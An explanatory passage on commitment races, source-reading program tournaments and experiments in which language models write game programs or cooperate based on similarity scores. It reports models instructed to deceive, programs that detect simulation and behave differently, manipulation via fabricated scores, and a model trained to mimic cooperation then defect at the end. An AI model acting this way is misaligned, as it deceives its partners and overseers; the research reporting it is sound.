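Kokotajlo argues that even highly intelligent agents could fall into this trap, though many people find that hard to believe because the trap is so obvious. The agents have to decide when to commit before they have finished becoming wise. They will weigh the value of further thought against the advantage of committing early, but because of that advantage they have an incentive to commit sooner than would be best for the group. He adds that an AI can bind itself more firmly than a person can, by altering its code. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to study them.

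A more specific answer is to make unfair demands unprofitable without always refusing them. Suppose two programs are dividing 10, and one regards 5 each as fair. If its opponent demands 6, the program accepts the remaining 4 with probability 0.8. Otherwise it holds out for 5, and both get nothing. The opponent then gets 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 on average by demanding 6, less than the 5 it would get from a fair demand, so an opponent that knows this has no reason to demand 6. If it does so anyway, the program still gets 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 on average, while always refusing would leave it with nothing.

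But the opponent has to know or expect this policy when it chooses its demand. If it expected the program to give way every time, it may already have committed to 6. The two sides must also agree that 5 is fair, though a policy of this kind limits the damage if they disagree slightly.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) originally argued that an agent can resist such pressure by not simulating the other agent until after committing. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The revised claim is that if both sides race, the proposed method can keep a slight overlap between their commitments from leading to disaster.

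A waiting period before commitments become binding could also help, because each side could withdraw its own commitment after seeing the others'. But everyone would have to accept the delay, and the sides might start a new race to commit to what they will do when the period ends.

Greater intelligence may not solve this problem, because the other agents become more intelligent too. A stronger Go program is more likely to beat a human, but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. More capable agents may get better at both coordinating and gaining an advantage over each other, and it isn't clear which ability will grow faster.

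## Experiments with submitted programs and language models

In the theory, every player has chosen a good program or decision rule. Tournaments and experiments give some idea of what people and language models do when they can read or predict one another.

### Tournaments of source-reading programs

LessWrong's first tournament of this kind drew 21 programs written in the programming language Scheme. Each pair played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry that runs its opponent against a program that always cooperates, and cooperates if the opponent cooperates with that program.

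The winning program, by Margaret Sy, never read its opponent's code and defected at random about 80% of the time. The second- and third-place programs also ignored the code and chose at random.

Luck greatly affected this result. Three programs that always cooperated finished with 24, 26 and 28 points. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times, Sy's program came third on average. The program that came first cooperated with unconditional cooperators and, against everyone else, waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and score 0 instead of the 1 point for mutual defection. Oesterheld told Filan that many of the early entries only checked for particular words in the opponent's code, which had little to do with the strategic problem.

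The prediction-market site Manifold later hosted a repeated version, with a limit of 240 characters of JavaScript per program. Before each move, the winning program ran three simulations to predict what its opponent would do now and what the opponent would do in the next two rounds if it faced two defections in a row. If the predictions were "cooperate, defect, defect", the program played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected. It therefore cooperated with opponents that would retaliate and exploited those that wouldn't. This test is possible in a repeated game because a program can simulate its opponent's response to an invented history.

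The simulated opponent received the code of tit for tat instead of the winner's own code, which prevented an endless regress. The winner also had to hide the simulation, because the organiser's function for simulating opponents differed slightly from a real match. One entry shut down the whole tournament whenever it detected the difference, which disqualified the program simulating it. The winner used its own version of the function, which opponents could not distinguish from a real match.

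Each person could enter three programs and bet on the result. Filan realised afterwards that he should have written two programs to help the third, and bet on the third.

### Language models as programmers

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs. They first tested whether models can predict what a program will do. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked twelve models whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. To keep the models from relying on names such as "TitForTat", they also tested versions of the code without comments or class names, and versions with every name replaced by a random string.

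The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged 88% of the programs without class names correctly and 84% of those with random names. Weaker models needed instructions to reason step by step, which raised Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40% to 80%. The models did worse on programs that randomise.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But the task is much easier than playing a program game. An unconditional cooperator doesn't read its opponent's code, so a model can answer without working out how two programs reason about each other.

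In the main experiment, Kimi K2 wrote the programs for both players. Each pair of programs played ten rounds of a game. Each author then saw the other's code and the results, and could rewrite its own program, for ten versions in all. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid, and each gains 1 point for taking a coin of their own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave each author one of three instructions: to maximise its score, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to do so with deception where it helped.

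The instructions clearly affected the code. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found the most attempts at exploitation in programs by deceptive authors, who were also the only ones to use feints (code designed mainly to mislead the opponent) regularly. Cooperative authors mostly wrote defences. One deceptive author produced a Coin Game program that simulated a greedy reply to each of its possible moves and picked the move with the best resulting score. The judge also read each author's description of its strategy, so its labels may partly reflect stated intentions.

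Deceptive authors did not substantially outscore their opponents, and all three types of author generally did best when paired with cooperative authors. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate how a population of the three types would evolve. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative authors and a population of deceptive authors were both stable.

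Reading code may not have contributed much to the cooperation. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first version and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler and ended up as variants of tit for tat, which works in a repeated game even if the players can't read each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the results as approximate program equilibria, but their population model compares only three types of author. A program equilibrium requires that no player could do better by submitting a different program.

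Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini write each player's program in reply to the other's. The players take turns, and on each turn o4-mini reads the opponent's current code, writes a program, and revises it using error messages and the payoffs from trial games. The finished program never reads the opponent's code, so only o4-mini responds to that code, when it writes and revises the program.

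The method quickly found the best outcome in three small games where both players receive the same payoff. One of these games has a large penalty for failing to coordinate. Both players get 11 if both choose the first action, but −30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. In a harder game, where two players have to collect food together on a grid, results varied widely and got worse in the later steps. No player can gain by betraying a partner in any of these games, so the results are evidence about coordination, not about the Prisoner's Dilemma.

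### Telling a model how similar its opponent is

A language model will often have no access to its opponent's code. Its only information may be that the opponent is similar to it, such as another model from the same company. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models respond to this kind of information in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

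Kundu and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points and that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, where X ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The prompt defined this similarity score as how similarly the two agents reason about the same strategic problem, and stated that the other agent had the same information. Each agent gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The model answered with a probability for each action, and the researchers collected ten answers for every combination of model and similarity score.

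If the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The scores had very different effects:

| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B** | Jumps from 0% to 100% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20** | Climbs more gradually from 0% to 100% |
| **Qwen 3.5 27B** | Increases from 0% to 100% |
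| **GPT-5.4 mini** | Stays at 0% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | Mixes both actions at every score, with slowly rising cooperation |

The six models in the first three rows all reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%.

Ten answers are enough to separate these patterns but not to measure them precisely. A rate of 70% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the true height of Claude Haiku 4.5's peak is uncertain, but the fall from 70% to 0% is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the model's written reasoning suggests a cause. At a score of 100%, the reasoning is that both players will think identically, see that defection dominates, and therefore defect. GPT-5.4 mini's answers contain the same argument. Hofstadter's superrational players also start from the premise that both will reach the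 same answer, but they conclude that they should cooperate.

### Similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues propose an equilibrium concept to describe the models that do cooperate. Suppose both players in a symmetric game follow the same strategy s, and one of them considers switching to s′. In a Nash equilibrium, the player assumes that the opponent will stay with s. In a similarity equilibrium, the player assumes that the opponent will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise stay with s. The pair is in equilibrium if no switch looks profitable on that assumption:

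u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b·s′ + (1 − b)·s)

Here u is the player's expected payoff, and its first argument is the player's own strategy. If b is 0, this is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, the players must use whichever shared strategy is best for both, as Hofstadter recommended.

Take mutual cooperation with the standard payoffs. A player who switches to defection expects the opponent to switch too with probability b, for a payoff of 0, and otherwise to keep cooperating, for a payoff of 3. Cooperation is stable as long as

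3(1 − b) ≤ 2, so b must be at least 1/3.

From mutual defection, a player who switches to cooperation expects 2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1, which is a gain when b exceeds 1/3. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium when b is above 1/3, and mutual defection is the only one when b is below it. With the payoffs in the experiment, the threshold is 1/2.

An EDT agent playing against an imperfect copy needed a probability of more than 2/3 that the two acts match, but the two thresholds describe the same degree of dependence. If the acts match with probability 2/3, the opponent cooperates with probability 2/3 when you cooperate and 1/3 when you defect, a difference of 1/3.

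The models' reasoning contains both interpretations of the score. In one answer at 80%, Claude Haiku 4.5 treats the score as the probability that the acts match. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so it cooperates. This calculation favours cooperation only above 75%. More often, the models assume that an opponent who doesn't make the same choice will simply defect, which favours cooperation at any score above 50%. This difference may partly explain why the models don't all switch at the same score.

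Some games have no similarity equilibrium. One example, for any b between 0 and 1, is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which winning pays 2, losing pays −2 and a tie pays 1. If both players choose rock, each gets 1. A player who switches to paper expects 2(1 − b) + b = 2 − b, which is more than 1. If both choose evenly at random, each gets 1/3 on average. A player who switches to always choosing rock expects (1 − b)/3 + b, which is more than 1/3. Kundu and colleagues prove that every other shared strategy fails too.

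The concept depends on a step that a causal decision theorist rejects, because the score is fixed before anyone chooses and so defecting doesn't cause the opponent to defect. The threshold policies in Oesterheld and colleagues' 2023 work don't need this step. There, the choice of policy affects the number that the opponent's policy receives, so even a designer who follows CDT has a reason to choose a cooperative policy. Kundu and colleagues accept that their concept applies only if players reason somewhat like EDT agents, and offer it mainly as a description of what language models do.

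The theory describes the models' behaviour in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma quite well. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, and for defecting against a cooperator from 3 to 6, lowers the predicted threshold from 50% to 20%. Raising them to 10 and 11 lowers it to 10%. With these payoffs, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate almost fully at scores between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 doesn't change the predicted threshold, and it made no real difference to the models' answers. When Gemini used more reasoning, its switch to cooperation became sharper, as the theory predicts.

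It works less well with three players. In a game where each player can contribute to a common pool, the predicted threshold is again 50%. Of the five models tested, only Gemini cooperated at high rates once the score reached 60%. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether.

### The reasons models give

Another language model searched the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important for every model at every score, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers. This suggests that the models cooperate because they reason that it benefits them, not out of generosity. However, the prompt told them to maximise their own points, so it is unclear how they would reason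 without that instruction.

A model's written reasoning may not produce its choice, but the experiments with different payoffs suggest that it does here. The switch moved to roughly the point given by the model's calculations, which would be surprising if those calculations had no influence on the choice.

Kundu and colleagues report that Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) gave models a simpler signal, namely whether the other player would reach the same conclusion, and found that cooperation depended on this expectation rather than on whether the two players were the same model.

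Oesterheld and other researchers have also compiled questions about Newcomb-like problems to test whether models lean towards CDT or EDT. Kundu and colleagues report that more capable models gave answers more favourable to EDT, and that Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 found the same trend. If the trend continues, stronger models may be more willing to cooperate with similar opponents. The main similarity experiments can't confirm this, because Kundu and colleagues chose models partly for their low cost and used low reasoning effort where possible.

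### Wording and noise

The answers also depend on how the prompt describes similarity. The first version said only that the model was X% similar to its opponent, and the models interpreted this in at least three incompatible ways. Kundu and colleagues revised the wording until one interpretation predominated.

They also described the same information as a percentage of difference. Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini behaved much as before. Gemma now cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected. An agent that calculates expected payoffs should treat "80% similar" and "20% different" alike.

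A more serious problem is that some models respond to scores that carry no information. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when they were told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In another experiment, the prompt named the test that the score supposedly came from. Seven of the tests were published sets of questions on subjects such as moral dilemmas, personality and expert knowledge. Two others compared random sequences of die rolls or coin tosses that had nothing to do with the models' behaviour.

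For most models, the source of the score made little difference. Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated because of matching coin tosses, although the prompt encouraged them to consider whether the test was relevant. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated these scores as noise, and when the score was 100%, one still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other about 67%. GPT-5.4 mini defects whatever the score, which is the only reason it was not misled. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use fabricated scores to manipulate deployed agents.

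Naming a test also changed Claude Haiku 4.5's earlier pattern. Its cooperation kept rising at high scores instead of collapsing, and was generally high from 60% up. The odd peak at 80% therefore seems to come from one prompt rather than a stable trait of the model.

### From a score to the opponent's actual behaviour

Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores for five of the models: Gemini, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Gemma. One method counts how often two models give the same answers to a set of questions. In the second, each model reads the other's answers and reasoning and estimates how similar the two models are, without being shown its own answers or told that the estimate will matter later. The models then played one another with these scores.

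In this game, the average payoff is always 1 plus the average rate of cooperation, so the payoffs that Kundu and colleagues report imply these rates:

| Questions behind the score | Cooperation, score from matching answers | Cooperation, score from the models' own estimates |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral dilemmas** | 73% | 73% |
| **Personality test** | 71% | 63% |
| **Newcomb-like problems** | 43% | 55% |
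| **Expert exam questions** | 2% | 62% |

The models often disagree on the exam questions, so similarity scores based on matching answers are low and the models almost never cooperate. When they judge the similarity themselves, they rate one another as much more alike and cooperate far more often.

Kundu and colleagues compare these payoffs with those Tewolde and others (2026) measured for other ways of getting language models to cooperate. Scores from matching answers to the moral or personality questions rank second, behind enforceable contracts and just ahead of a mediator who can act for the players. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used somewhat different models.

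The highest rate of cooperation in any version was 80%, when models estimated their similarity from one another's explanations on the personality test. The rate would be the same if four models always cooperated and GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Each of the four would then get 0 against GPT-5.4 mini, which would get 3. FairBot's proofs protect it from such losses, but a similarity score doesn't protect a model, since another model can share its views on moral dilemmas and still defect.

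More relevant evidence might help. Kundu and colleagues report that the agents in experiments by Meulemans and others (2026) see complete records of earlier play and infer for themselves how similar they are. A developer could still train a model to match another's answers and past moves and to defect only in the final game. Its score and record would look the same as a cooperating model's.
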